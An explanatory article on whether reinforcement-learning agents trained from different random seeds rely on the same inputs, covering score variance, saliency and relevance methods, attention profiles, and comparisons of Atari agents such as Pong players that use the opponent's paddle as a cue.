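# Do reinforcement-learning agents trained from different random seeds rely on the same inputs?

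## What does a random seed change, and what does it mean to rely on an input?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task such as playing a game or controlling a robot. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself so that later actions earn more. Training involves many random events, and a single number, the random seed, determines how they turn out. Two agents with the same design, learning algorithm and task can therefore turn out differently if their seeds differ. They may earn different scores. They may also earn similar scores while basing their actions on different parts of what they observe, which is harder to detect because comparing scores doesn't reveal it.

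Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, illustrates the parts of such a system. The agent and a built-in computer opponent each move a paddle to hit a ball back and forth. At each step the agent receives an observation, usually the last four frames of the screen in black and white, and chooses an action. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists six actions: the paddle can stay, move up or move down, each with or without the fire button that starts play. The reward is +1 when the opponent misses the ball and −1 when the agent does. The first side to reach 21 points wins, so the total reward of a game, called the return, is between −21 and 21.

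An agent's policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. A neural network with adjustable numbers, called weights and written θ, computes the probability π_θ(a | s) of taking action a given observation s. Training changes θ to raise the expected return, E[Σ γ^t r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes earlier rewards count for more. The return depends only on rewards, so training can reinforce any use of the pixels that wins points, whether or not the policy tracks the ball.

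### What the seed fixes

Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. In a training run, these numbers set the agent's initial weights. They also determine which actions the agent tries as it explores, because its policy gives only probabilities from which actions are sampled. The environment can use random numbers too. Many Atari experiments begin each game with a random number of idle steps and sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. If a task has many levels, such as a set of generated mazes, the seed also determines the order in which the agent plays them.

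Copies are agents trained independently with the same architecture, algorithm, settings and task, differing only in the seed. No weights are copied between them. The program code has to match too, because different implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran three public implementations of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The implementations used the same settings, and their mean final returns over five runs each were 1,939, 834 and 205.

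*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares the sources of difference between agents to nature (the initial weights) and nurture (the stream of data an agent sees). The data stream is a weak source of difference between image classifiers, because two classifiers with different seeds see the same labelled photographs in a different order. But a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data, and the quality of those data depends on what it has learned so far.

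In Pong, for example, one copy's initial weights might happen to send its paddle towards the top of the screen. It would then return mostly high balls, so most of its rallies and updates would involve them. As it got better at returning high balls, it would go to the top more often. Another copy might start near the bottom and collect different rallies. Small early differences can grow in this way, and the copies have no shared training data to reduce them.

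### How far the scores spread

Researchers first documented the effect of random seeds in agents' scores. Henderson and colleagues trained ten TRPO agents on HalfCheetah with identical settings but different seeds, divided them into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a two-sample t-test over the course of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that runs of the same algorithm can appear to come from different ones, but not how often that happens. Still, some published comparisons at the time averaged fewer than five runs.

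An average over seeds also mixes differences between trained agents with differences between games played by the same agent. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, separated the two by training ten copies for each combination of three algorithms and five Atari games, then letting every trained agent play 100 games. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, one set of ten copies averaged 209.3 points with a standard error of 3.2, but individual games covered nearly the whole range of scores possible on the first level. In Q\*bert, agents trained with an algorithm called A2C averaged 2,425 points, which was one of their least frequent scores because the results fell into two clumps on either side of it. For some combinations, all ten copies had much the same distribution of scores. With only a handful of games per copy, they would have looked different because each agent's score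 varied from game to game. Likewise, anyone comparing what copies rely on can mistake noise for an effect of the seed if they make too few observations of each copy.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this variation by training 100 agents per task with each of several algorithms. They divided the difference between the 5th and 95th percentiles of average return by the range of scores on the task. A value of 30% means that the middle 90% of agents span 30% of that range.

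| Algorithm | Tasks averaged | Spread, whole training | Spread, last stretch of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21 simulated bodies | 29% | 33% |
| SAC | 21 simulated bodies | 20% | 25% |
| TD-MPC | 21 simulated bodies | 12% | 11% |
| TD-MPC2 | 21 simulated bodies | 18% | 17% |
| DQN | 5 Atari games | 17% | 24% |
| Rainbow | 5 Atari games | 14% | 21% |

Some cases are much more extreme than the averages. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the runs with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, one of the most widely used algorithms) failed. For comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood also trained supervised networks on fixed sets of labelled images, and the spread in those runs never exceeded 5%.

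A plausible reason for that gap is that the agents generate their own training data. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Its agents learned from fixed recordings instead of their own play, and the variance of their success rates between seeds averaged 0.0025 to 0.0043, depending on the environment, which corresponds to a typical deviation of five to seven percentage points. But the tasks, algorithms and measures all differ from those of Tanaka and Mahmood, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

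With this much spread, averages over a few copies are unreliable. The error of an average over n copies shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many copies. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning on pretrained models, estimates that detecting a gain of five percentage points takes 16 seeds per method, and a gain of two points takes about a hundred. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on eight tasks and computed how uncertain the mean score would have been with fewer. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five.

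### Reliance, and three things called attention

We can't tell from these numbers which pixels an agent uses. An agent relies on an input to the degree that changing the input would change what the agent does. We can't determine this from a recording of ordinary play, because the recording doesn't show what the agent would have done if the input had been different. Researchers often speak of "attention" instead, but they use the word for three different quantities.

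Some networks have built-in attention. For each observation, they compute a weight for each region of the image and scale that region's features by it. A large weight means that much of the region's information passes to the later layers, but those layers may cancel it out.

To make a saliency map, a researcher takes a trained network and applies an external method that scores each pixel by its influence on the network's output (the formula varies by method). The researcher then adds up the scores that fall on each object, such as the ball or a paddle. When people say that an agent attends to an object, they usually mean the share of the scores that falls on it. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) base their analysis in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* on these shares. They caution that the shares alone cannot establish whether the policy uses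 the features in question, so they also test the agents' behaviour.

An intervention test changes an input or a situation and records whether the behaviour changes. Only this kind of test measures reliance directly. One family of saliency methods is similar, because it also alters pixels and records how the network's output changes. But the output can change without changing which action the agent chooses, and a single different action may not lower the score.

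In Pong, a map and an intervention can give very different impressions of what an agent relies on. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made maps for trained Pong agents, and these highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But when they made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, the scores, averaged over three seeds, fell to the level of random play. An earlier paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), mapped a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the saliency was almost entirely on the agent's own paddle, with hardly any on the ball. The two papers used different agents and methods, so the contrast can't be attributed to the seed.

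Interventions also have a weakness. The agent never saw a screen without an opponent in training, so it might fail because the picture is strange and not because it lacks the information. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe a second modification that partly answers this objection. The opponent stays on the screen but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, so every object looks normal but the opponent's position is no longer linked to the ball's. Performance drops here too, and they conclude that altering the environment is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly.

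### Two cues that always agree

An agent might watch the opponent's paddle because it shows roughly where the ball is. The game moves that paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the two heights are strongly correlated. Delfosse and colleagues measured the correlation at more than 99%, and they add that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the steadier guide. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents might rely on the paddle. In its own version of Pong, agents often reached 21 points against an opponent that always followed the ball, but the baseline agent could not get past 15 against one that followed the ball only half the time. This evidence is indirect, since the two opponents also play differently.

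An agent can play Pong well by following the ball alone. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the inputs of an agent that works with lists of objects, the agent could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. The training task can therefore be solved by a policy that follows the ball or by one that relies on the opponent's paddle, and it is called underspecified because it does not determine which one an agent learns.

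As a toy example, let b be the height of the ball and o the height of the opponent's paddle, and suppose that an agent steers its own paddle to the height w·b + (1 − w)·o, where training sets w between 0 and 1. As long as o equals b, the target is b for every w, so all values of w earn the same points. If we then freeze the opponent's paddle at a height o′, the agent's paddle misses the centre of the ball by (1 − w)·|o′ − b|, which is zero when w = 1 and the full distance when w = 0.

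Equal scores therefore do not establish that agents rely on the same inputs. Scores are even less informative in a game with a maximum score, because they cannot distinguish between agents that all win 21 to 0. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) shows a PPO agent that reaches the maximum score in ordinary Pong but moves down and misses the ball when the opponent is hidden. Different scores do not establish that agents rely on different inputs either, since two agents may follow the same cue and score differently because one reacts late.

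Underspecification allows several outcomes, but different seeds won't necessarily produce different ones. Something else in the training, such as the flicker of the ball, could lead every copy to the same w. The Pong result suggests this. Random play scores close to the minimum, and the average would have stayed well above that level if even one of the three copies had kept returning the ball without seeing the opponent.

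In other settings the seed appears to matter. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies with a reward for accuracy from three seeds, then used perturbations to measure a "dependence gap" in their behaviour, which came out at +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each value was statistically significant against that run's own controls, so a researcher with only one run would have reported a significant result whose sign depended on the seed. Three runs are too few to show how common such reversals are. Testing whether agents trained from different seeds divide between two cues that agreed throughout training requires separating the cues afterwards and testing many agents, which researchers have done in mazes.

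## How can the inputs that two agents rely on be compared?

An agent's route through a maze can show which of two cues it follows, but most games don't allow such a direct test. A screen of Breakout shows a ball, a paddle, rows of bricks and a score, and an agent might use any combination of them. Studies of these games therefore usually start with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences the agent, and compare the share of saliency that falls on each object. Choices at each step, from scoring the pixels to measuring the distance between agents, can make two agents look more or less alike.

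### Scoring the pixels

The simplest score is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derive it from a linear model. Suppose a network computed an output score as S(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w gives each pixel a weight and b is a constant. The pixels with the largest weights, positive or negative, would then have the most influence on the score. Real networks aren't linear, but near any particular image x₀ a linear function approximates them, and its weights are the derivatives of S at x₀. The saliency of pixel i is the size of its derivative:

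M_i = |∂S/∂x_i|

A single backward pass through the network gives these values for all pixels. A high value means that a tiny change in the pixel would change the score a lot.

The toy Pong agent's target height was w·b + (1 − w)·o, so the derivatives are w for the ball and 1 − w for the opponent's paddle. A copy with w = 0.9 would have 90% of its saliency on the ball, and a copy with w = 0.2 would have 20%. In this simple case, the gradient distinguishes the two policies even if the two cues agree in every frame.

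In real networks the gradient has two weaknesses, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, describe for image classifiers. The first is saturation. Imagine a neuron whose output rises with its input up to 1 and then stays there. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although removing the input would cut the output from 1 to 0. The second is that gradients can fluctuate sharply. Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps from a photograph to a slightly noisier version that looks identical to the human eye. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the signed gradients g over n noisy versions of the image:

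ĝ(x) = (1/n) Σ g(x + ε_k), where each ε_k is random noise with standard deviation σ

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. The maps were judged by eye, since nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Averaging reduces the fluctuations but doesn't necessarily fix saturation. At an input of 2, for example, small amounts of noise leave the neuron on its plateau, where the gradient is still zero.

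Perturbation methods make a visible change to the image instead. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, the source of the Pong map with hardly any saliency on the ball, blurs one small area of the frame I at a time:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − G) + A ⊙ G

Here A is a blurred version of the whole frame, and G is a soft round mask with its centre at the pixel (i, j) and a standard deviation of five pixels. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The saliency of the location is half the squared change in the network's action scores, before the network converts them to probabilities:

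S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

Testing every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 frame takes 256 runs of the network. The method uses a blur because a grey patch would add edges and colours that the network might react to. Blurring the ball only makes its position less certain. The result approximates the gradient in the direction from the original frame to the blurred one, whereas an ordinary gradient can point towards images that make no visual sense.

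The method blurs only the current frame, but the agents in that paper also have a memory of earlier frames. Its maps therefore show what the current frame adds to what is already in memory. A low score for the ball could mean that the agent ignores the ball, or that it has already worked out where the ball is going. The paper favours the second explanation for its Pong agent, because the ball and the opponent move in a fully predictable way.

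### Dividing up the output with LRP

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different approach. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Neuron i, with activation x_i, contributes z_ij = x_i·w_ij to neuron j in the next layer. If the contributions to j add up to z_j, neuron i receives the corresponding fraction of j's relevance:

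R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

The relevance of neuron i is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons above it. Since the fractions for each j add up to 1, every layer has the same total relevance (the conservation property), and the relevances of the pixels add up to the output score.

A small network might have two inputs, the ball and the bricks, and two hidden neurons. The first neuron receives 3 from the ball and 1 from the bricks, and contributes 6 to the output. The second receives 1 from each and contributes 4, so the output is 10. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the 6 in the ratio 3:1, giving 4.5 to the ball and 1.5 to the bricks. It divides the 4 equally, giving 2 to each. The ball ends up with 6.5 and the bricks with 3.5, which add up to the output of 10.

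LRP and the gradient measure different things. Suppose the toy Pong agent has w = 0.5, the ball is at height 0.8 and the opponent's paddle is at 0.2. The gradient gives each of them 50%, because moving either one would shift the target equally. LRP gives the ball 0.4 and the paddle 0.1, or 80% and 20%, because most of the current target height comes from the ball. The two methods agree whenever the ball and the paddle are at the same height. In a real network, they can also disagree on ordinary frames.

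Conservation doesn't determine a unique map. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, including some that give meaningless maps. The rule above also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives +5 and −4.9, its total input is 0.1, so the two sources get 50 times and −49 times its relevance. The network's constant terms, called biases, also absorb some of the relevance, so conservation is only approximate.

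For agents that play Atari games, Beylier and colleagues avoid the instability by counting only positive contributions, so their maps show what raised a neuron's activation but not what lowered it. For the first layer, they replace the contributions with squared weights, w_ij². Under the original rule, a black pixel, which has value 0, would always get zero relevance, even if the agent responded to a dark area, such as a gap in a wall of bricks. Squared weights don't depend on the pixel's value, so black pixels can also receive relevance.

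### From pixels to an attention profile

An agent that sees four frames of 84 × 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs, so a saliency map is too large to compare by eye across dozens of agents. Beylier and colleagues reduce each map to a few numbers, one for each object, and call the result a hierarchical-attention profile.

They start at the last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons in their Atari networks and sits just before the output. A first LRP pass gives each neuron k in this layer a relevance R_k. They keep the smallest set of neurons that together hold at least 90% of the total, which reduces noise and computing time. They then trace each of these neurons back to the pixels separately. For this second pass they set the neuron's relevance to 1 and that of all the others to 0, so the pass produces a map for that neuron alone. Finally they add up the map's values within each object, multiply by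 R_k, sum over the neurons and average over the observations:

h(o) = (1/|X|) Σ_x Σ_k R_k(x) · Σ_p R_p^(k)(x)

The first sum runs over the observations in the set X, the second over the selected neurons and the third over the pixels of object o.

Suppose three neurons have relevances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a single observation. The first two together reach the 90% threshold, so the third is left out. The first neuron's map is 70% on the ball, 10% on the bricks and 20% on the background, and the second's is 20%, 60% and 20%. The ball gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, and the bricks get 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.24. The ball therefore has 67% of the attention on these two objects, and the bricks have 33%. These shares leave out the 0.18 on the background, and the omitted part can be large. In a version of Pong that Beylier and colleagues built, the gradient, SmoothGrad and blur methods each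 put more than 60% of the saliency on the background.

The last hidden layer makes it easier to compare algorithms whose outputs have different meanings. A2C and PPO produce action probabilities and an estimate of the future reward, while DQN estimates the future reward of each possible action. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that DQN's estimates combine how good the situation is with how much better one action is than another. A brick that is about to break could raise the estimates for all actions equally, which would make it relevant to the output without affecting the agent's choice. Using the same layer for every algorithm doesn't remove this ambiguity, because DQN's first LRP pass still starts from these combined estimates.

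To check their results with the other saliency methods, Beylier and colleagues measured how each pixel affects the activations in the last hidden layer, then summed the absolute values for each object. Their formulas for this check don't weight the neurons by relevance to the output, so a neuron that barely affects the output can contribute as much as one that determines the action.

Another choice is whether to add up or average the relevance within an object. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) used an earlier version of the profile that averaged it over the object's non-zero pixels. Suppose a ball has 4 pixels with a relevance of 0.05 each, and the bricks have 400 pixels with 0.002 each. The sums are 0.2 and 0.8, so the bricks get 80% of the attention. With averages, the ball gets 96%.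 The sum measures how much of the decision can be traced to the whole object, while the average measures how concentrated the relevance is. Object size alone can't explain a difference between copies scored in the same way on the same frames, because the objects are the same size for every copy. But it can affect whether an agent is found to attend mostly to the bricks.

### Why all agents need the same frames

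Agents that play differently also see different frames. One Breakout agent may dig a tunnel through the wall early on while another clears the bricks row by row. If a researcher scored each agent on frames from its own games, the profile would depend on both how the agent uses the screen and what happened to be on it. Suppose that two agents follow the same policy, with 80% of their attention on the ball when it approaches and 40% when it moves away. If the ball approaches in half of one agent's frames and three quarters of the other's, their average attention to the ball will be 60% and 70%, even though their policies are identical.

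Beylier and colleagues therefore made one set of observations for each environment and used it for every agent, algorithm and stage of training. They took three observations from each of ten trained and ten untrained A2C agents, all with different seeds, and drew 50 from the resulting 60. Including untrained agents adds situations that good players rarely reach. Each observation consisted of four consecutive frames. They accepted an observation only if all the labelled objects were present, no objects overlapped and it wasn't already in the set. For Atari games, they read the positions of moving objects from the game's memory.

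Fixed observations also help when an agent's own games might not supply a valid set of frames. A Space Invaders agent that never learns to shoot, for example, may not produce frames containing all the required objects. LRP always gives the same profile for a given network and set of frames, so luck during play can't create a difference between copies.

The profile still depends on which 50 observations are chosen. They come from A2C agents, so situations typical of DQN agents may be missing, and the rule against overlaps excludes some moments when objects meet. When Beylier and colleagues repeated the Breakout analysis with frames generated at the time of each measurement, the main patterns stayed the same, but for DQN and its variant QR-DQN, the amount of attention on the ball and the bricks differed at some points in training. The researchers also varied the number of observations between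 5 and 200, which changed the values, but the overall pattern was consistent even with few observations.

That is reassuring when comparing an algorithm that puts 20% of its attention on the bricks with one that puts 60% there, but less so when comparing copies whose shares might be 60% and 70%. A researcher could score each copy on two separate sets of frames to measure how much its profile changes when the agent stays the same. Differences between copies would then count as differences between the agents only if they clearly exceeded this amount.

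### What object labels hide

A profile includes only the objects a researcher has labelled. Beylier and colleagues note that labels may hide relations such as distances and speeds, and these can be what distinguishes two policies. Agents receive four frames at once because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. One Pong copy might compare the ball's positions in all four frames and move to where it will arrive. Another might use only the latest position and chase the ball up and down. Both profiles could show 80% of relevance on the ball. Labelling the ball separately in each frame would help to tell the copies apart, because the second copy's relevance would be concentrated in the latest frame.

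Distances between objects are harder to capture. If both the ball and the agent's own paddle receive relevance, the agent might use the distance between them or react to each separately. The 2024 version of the profile adds a second measure that partly separates these cases by recording which combinations of objects individual neurons respond to. A neuron counts towards the combination of ball and paddle if both receive more than a quarter of the relevance of its strongest object and all other objects receive none. This shows that the neuron combines the two objects, but not what it computes from them.

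The comparison also depends on how finely the inputs are divided. In their experiments with simulated bodies, Beylier and colleagues sometimes use only two categories, vision and proprioception (the body's sense of its own position and movement). Two agents that both score 60% on vision could be relying on different parts of the image, such as the buttons or the arm. Finer categories would reveal this, but very small parts can fall below the resolution of the saliency map, which makes their scores unreliable.

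### Measuring the difference between two profiles

The most direct measure is the Euclidean distance, which treats the two profiles as points in space:

d(h, h′) = √Σ (h(o) − h′(o))²

The Euclidean distance between two agents' profiles is zero only if the profiles are identical, and it grows with the size of the differences. With just two objects whose shares add up to 1, the distance equals √2 times the difference between the agents' shares for either object.

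Rank correlation ignores the sizes and compares only the order of the objects. For n objects without ties, Spearman's coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / (n(n² − 1))

where D is the difference between an object's ranks in the two profiles. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. Kendall's coefficient looks at every pair of objects instead. It subtracts the number of pairs that the two profiles put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs.

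These measures can lead to opposite conclusions, as two invented pairs of Breakout agents show. The shares are listed in the order ball, paddle, bricks, score.

| First agent | Second agent | Euclidean distance | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.41, 0.39, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.39, 0.41, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

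The first two agents differ by 20 percentage points on the ball, but their rank correlation is perfect because the order is the same. The second two have nearly identical percentages, but their rank correlation is lower because the ball and the paddle swap places. With only four objects, a single swap changes the correlation a lot.

Rank correlation can also compare whole saliency maps, pixel by pixel. Huber and colleagues used Spearman's coefficient, along with two other measures of image similarity, to measure how much a map changes when they replace parts of a trained network with random weights. They compared each pair of maps again with one map inverted and kept the higher similarity, so that maps differing only in sign would count as alike. Every pixel has the same influence on Spearman's coefficient, so the order of thousands of barely relevant background pixels can outweigh that of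 the few that form the ball.

### Comparing groups of agents

Distances between pairs of agents don't show whether agents trained by the same algorithm are more alike than agents trained by different ones. For this, Beylier and colleagues use analysis of similarities (ANOSIM), a test based on ranks. It starts with the Euclidean distance between every pair of agents. With n agents there are M = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which the test ranks from the smallest distance (rank 1) to the largest (rank M). The test statistic is

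R = (mean rank of pairs between groups − mean rank of pairs within groups) / (M/2)

If every distance within groups is smaller than every distance between groups, the two mean ranks differ by M/2, so R is 1. If the grouping makes no difference, R is around 0. R is negative when agents in the same group tend to be further apart than agents in different groups.

For example, two agents trained with algorithm X might place 0.8 and 0.6 of their attention on the ball, while two trained with algorithm Y place 0.3 and 0.1 there. The rest of each agent's attention is on the bricks. These four agents form six pairs.

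| Shares on the ball | Algorithms | Distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | X and X | 0.28 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | Y and Y | 0.28 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | X and Y | 0.42 | 3 |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | X and Y | 0.71 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | X and Y | 0.71 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | X and Y | 0.99 | 6 |

Tied distances each get the average of their ranks. The mean rank is 1.5 within groups and (3 + 4.5 + 4.5 + 6)/4 = 4.5 between groups. This gives R = (4.5 − 1.5)/3 = 1, the highest possible value, although copies trained by the same algorithm differ by 20 percentage points. If the shares were 0.71 and 0.69 under X and 0.21 and 0.19 under Y, the copies would differ by only two points and R would still be 1. A high R therefore shows that the groups are separate but doesn't show that copies within a group agree closely.

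A low R doesn't show that copies disagree, either. Suppose the shares are 0.50 and 0.52 under X and 0.51 and 0.53 under Y. All four agents are within three percentage points of one another, yet R is −0.5, because the distances within the groups rank above three of the four distances between them.

To find out whether a value of R could be due to chance, the test repeatedly shuffles the group labels at random and recalculates R. The p-value is (b + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of shuffles and b is the number that give an R at least as high as the real one. Beylier and colleagues used 99 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which is the value they report for their comparisons of algorithms. Some of their captions give p < 0.01, which 99 shuffles can't produce.

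The p-value also depends on the number of agents. Four agents can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, including the real grouping. In the example with R = 1, about a third of the shuffles would reproduce that grouping, so p would be around 0.33. Beylier and colleagues had ten agents for each of four algorithms. Forty agents can form four groups of ten in about 2 × 10²⁰ ways, so a shuffle is very unlikely to recreate the real groups. But a low p-value, like a high R, indicates only that the algorithms are separated from each other.

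The test also cannot group the profiles by seed when each copy has only one, because there would be no distances within a group. Scoring every copy on several sets of frames would give each group several profiles. R could then show whether profiles differ more between copies than they do within the same copy from one set of frames to the next.

The most direct evidence of how closely copies agree is the distances between copies trained with the same algorithm, before the test converts them to ranks. Ten copies give 45 such distances. The worked example has one distance per algorithm, 0.28 in both cases, which corresponds to the difference of 20 percentage points that R does not show.

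## Do copies trained by the same algorithm attend to the same objects?

Copies trained by the same algorithm mostly attend to the same whole objects. Beylier and colleagues trained ten copies with each of four algorithms on each of four Atari games. Copies trained by the same algorithm usually had more similar attention profiles than agents trained by different ones. But in the group's own version of Pong, copies with similar profiles responded differently to the same part of the screen.

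### Four algorithms, four games

Two of the algorithms, A2C and PPO, learn only from the agent's recent play. The other two, DQN and QR-DQN, store past play and repeatedly draw training examples from it. All the agents had the same network architecture up to the output layer.

In Breakout, attention at first developed similarly across algorithms. Agents soon shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and their own paddle, before their scores had noticeably improved. Later, DQN and QR-DQN agents returned to the bricks, eventually giving them about 60% of their attention, while A2C and PPO agents stayed at about 20%. Differences in score can't explain this, because QR-DQN agents reached about 400 points, just like A2C and PPO agents. DQN agents levelled off at about 200.

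To test whether the agents used the bricks, Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour. The scores of DQN and QR-DQN agents collapsed, with a relative change approaching −1 (the loss of the entire score), while A2C and PPO agents played as before. When they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks instead, no algorithm's scores fell, so an unfamiliar colour somewhere on the screen wasn't enough to cause the collapse. A Breakout score can't fall by more than 100%, so an average loss close to that makes it unlikely that any individual DQN copy could do without the bricks' usual colour.

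For all four games, the researchers then used the ANOSIM test, which gives a statistic R, to compare the profiles of the 40 trained agents. If we randomly pick one pair of agents trained by the same algorithm and another pair trained by different algorithms, the probability that the first pair has more similar profiles is (1 + R)/2.

| Game | Labelled objects | R | Same-algorithm pair is closer |
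|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | ball, both paddles, both scores | 0.80 | 90% |
| Breakout | ball, paddle, bricks, score | 0.90 | 95% |
| Space Invaders | agent, hiding spots, shots, aliens, score | 0.88 | 94% |
| Ms. Pacman | agent, ghosts, lives, fruits, score | 0.93 | 96.5% |

The p-value was 0.01 in every game. In Pong, the same-algorithm pair was further apart than the different-algorithm pair in about one comparison out of ten. This may be because some copies differ a lot or because two of the algorithms produce similar profiles, but we can't tell which from R.

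In Breakout, copies trained by the same algorithm must usually resemble one another more than they resemble agents trained by the most similar algorithm, because attention to the bricks can't produce an R of 0.90 by itself. In 400 of the 600 pairs of agents trained by different algorithms, one agent gives the bricks about 60% of its attention and the other about 20%. The other 200 pairs combine A2C with PPO or DQN with QR-DQN, so both agents give the bricks a similar share. If the bricks were the only difference between the algorithms, same-algorithm pairs would be closer in all comparisons with the 400 pairs but in only half of those with the 200, which is 83% overall, or an R of 0.67. An R of 0.90 requires 95%, so same-algorithm pairs must also be closer in at least 85% of the comparisons with the 200.

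R doesn't measure how large the differences between copies are, because it uses only the ranks of the distances. The paper plots the distances within and between algorithms but gives no summary number for the spread within each algorithm.

The comparison also makes the seed's effect look relatively small, because agents trained by different algorithms differ in more than the learning rule. Beylier and colleagues follow the usual practice of treating the settings as part of the algorithm. For example, their PPO agents had a discount factor of 0.98 and their A2C agents 0.99, and the learning rates differed too. A high R shows that changing the seed affects attention less than changing the algorithm and its settings together.

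### Why DQN agents attend to the bricks

The replay buffer, which stores past play, might explain the difference in Breakout. An agent with a buffer can learn from the same event many times, so rare but informative events, such as a particular arrangement of bricks, have more influence on its training. Beylier and colleagues tested this by training DQN and QR-DQN agents with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps, using three agents per setting.

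Attention to the bricks rose from about 25% with small replay buffers to about 60% with large ones. A small buffer contains only recent play, so agents that use one learn from data similar to that used by A2C and PPO, and their attention profiles were also similar. DQN agents with small buffers scored about as well as those with large buffers and coped better when the bricks were recoloured. Buffer size had a weaker effect on QR-DQN, which suggests that something else also contributes to its dependence on the bricks.

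The experiment used only three agents per setting, and the paper's text gives no numbers for how much they varied. But the behavioural test agrees with the profiles, and the experiment changes only one setting, unlike a comparison between algorithms. It also suggests one reason why copies attend to the same objects. All DQN copies in the main experiment had a buffer of 100,000 steps, which would push them towards attending to the bricks whatever their seeds.

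Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, had already tracked the attention of DQN agents as they trained on Breakout. According to Beylier and colleagues, Lapuschkin's group measured the relevance of objects with LRP and linked the strategy that emerged to the network's depth and the size of the replay memory. Beylier's group also cites this work as evidence that saliency patterns are consistent within an algorithm, but their summary doesn't give the number of seeds, so we can't tell from it how many copies that consistency covers.

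### Fifty copies of a Pong player

Atari games are hard to modify, so Beylier and colleagues built their own Pong, in three designs, to study how the reward affects attention. The single-ball design is ordinary Pong. The distractor design adds a second ball that bounces off the walls and both paddles but never affects the reward. In the dual design, the second ball passes through the opponent's paddle, and the agent gets +1 for hitting it and −1 for missing it. The first ball is scored as in ordinary Pong in every design. When there are two balls, they start from the middle and move in the same horizontal direction but opposite vertical directions, so the agent has to choose which one to meet first.

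All the agents learned with A2C. The researchers followed ten agents of each design throughout training, and attention developed in the same order in all three designs. The agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the moving balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to their own paddle. The shift to their own paddle came late and coincided with the improvement in scores. The observations were fixed, so these changes came from the agents' weights. Early in training, the profiles hardly distinguished between objects that look alike, such as the two paddles.

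The shared order suggests that copies reach a solution in similar ways. But the paper describes consistency between designs and doesn't report how many individual agents followed the order. An average over ten agents can show an orderly sequence even if one or two of them skip a step.

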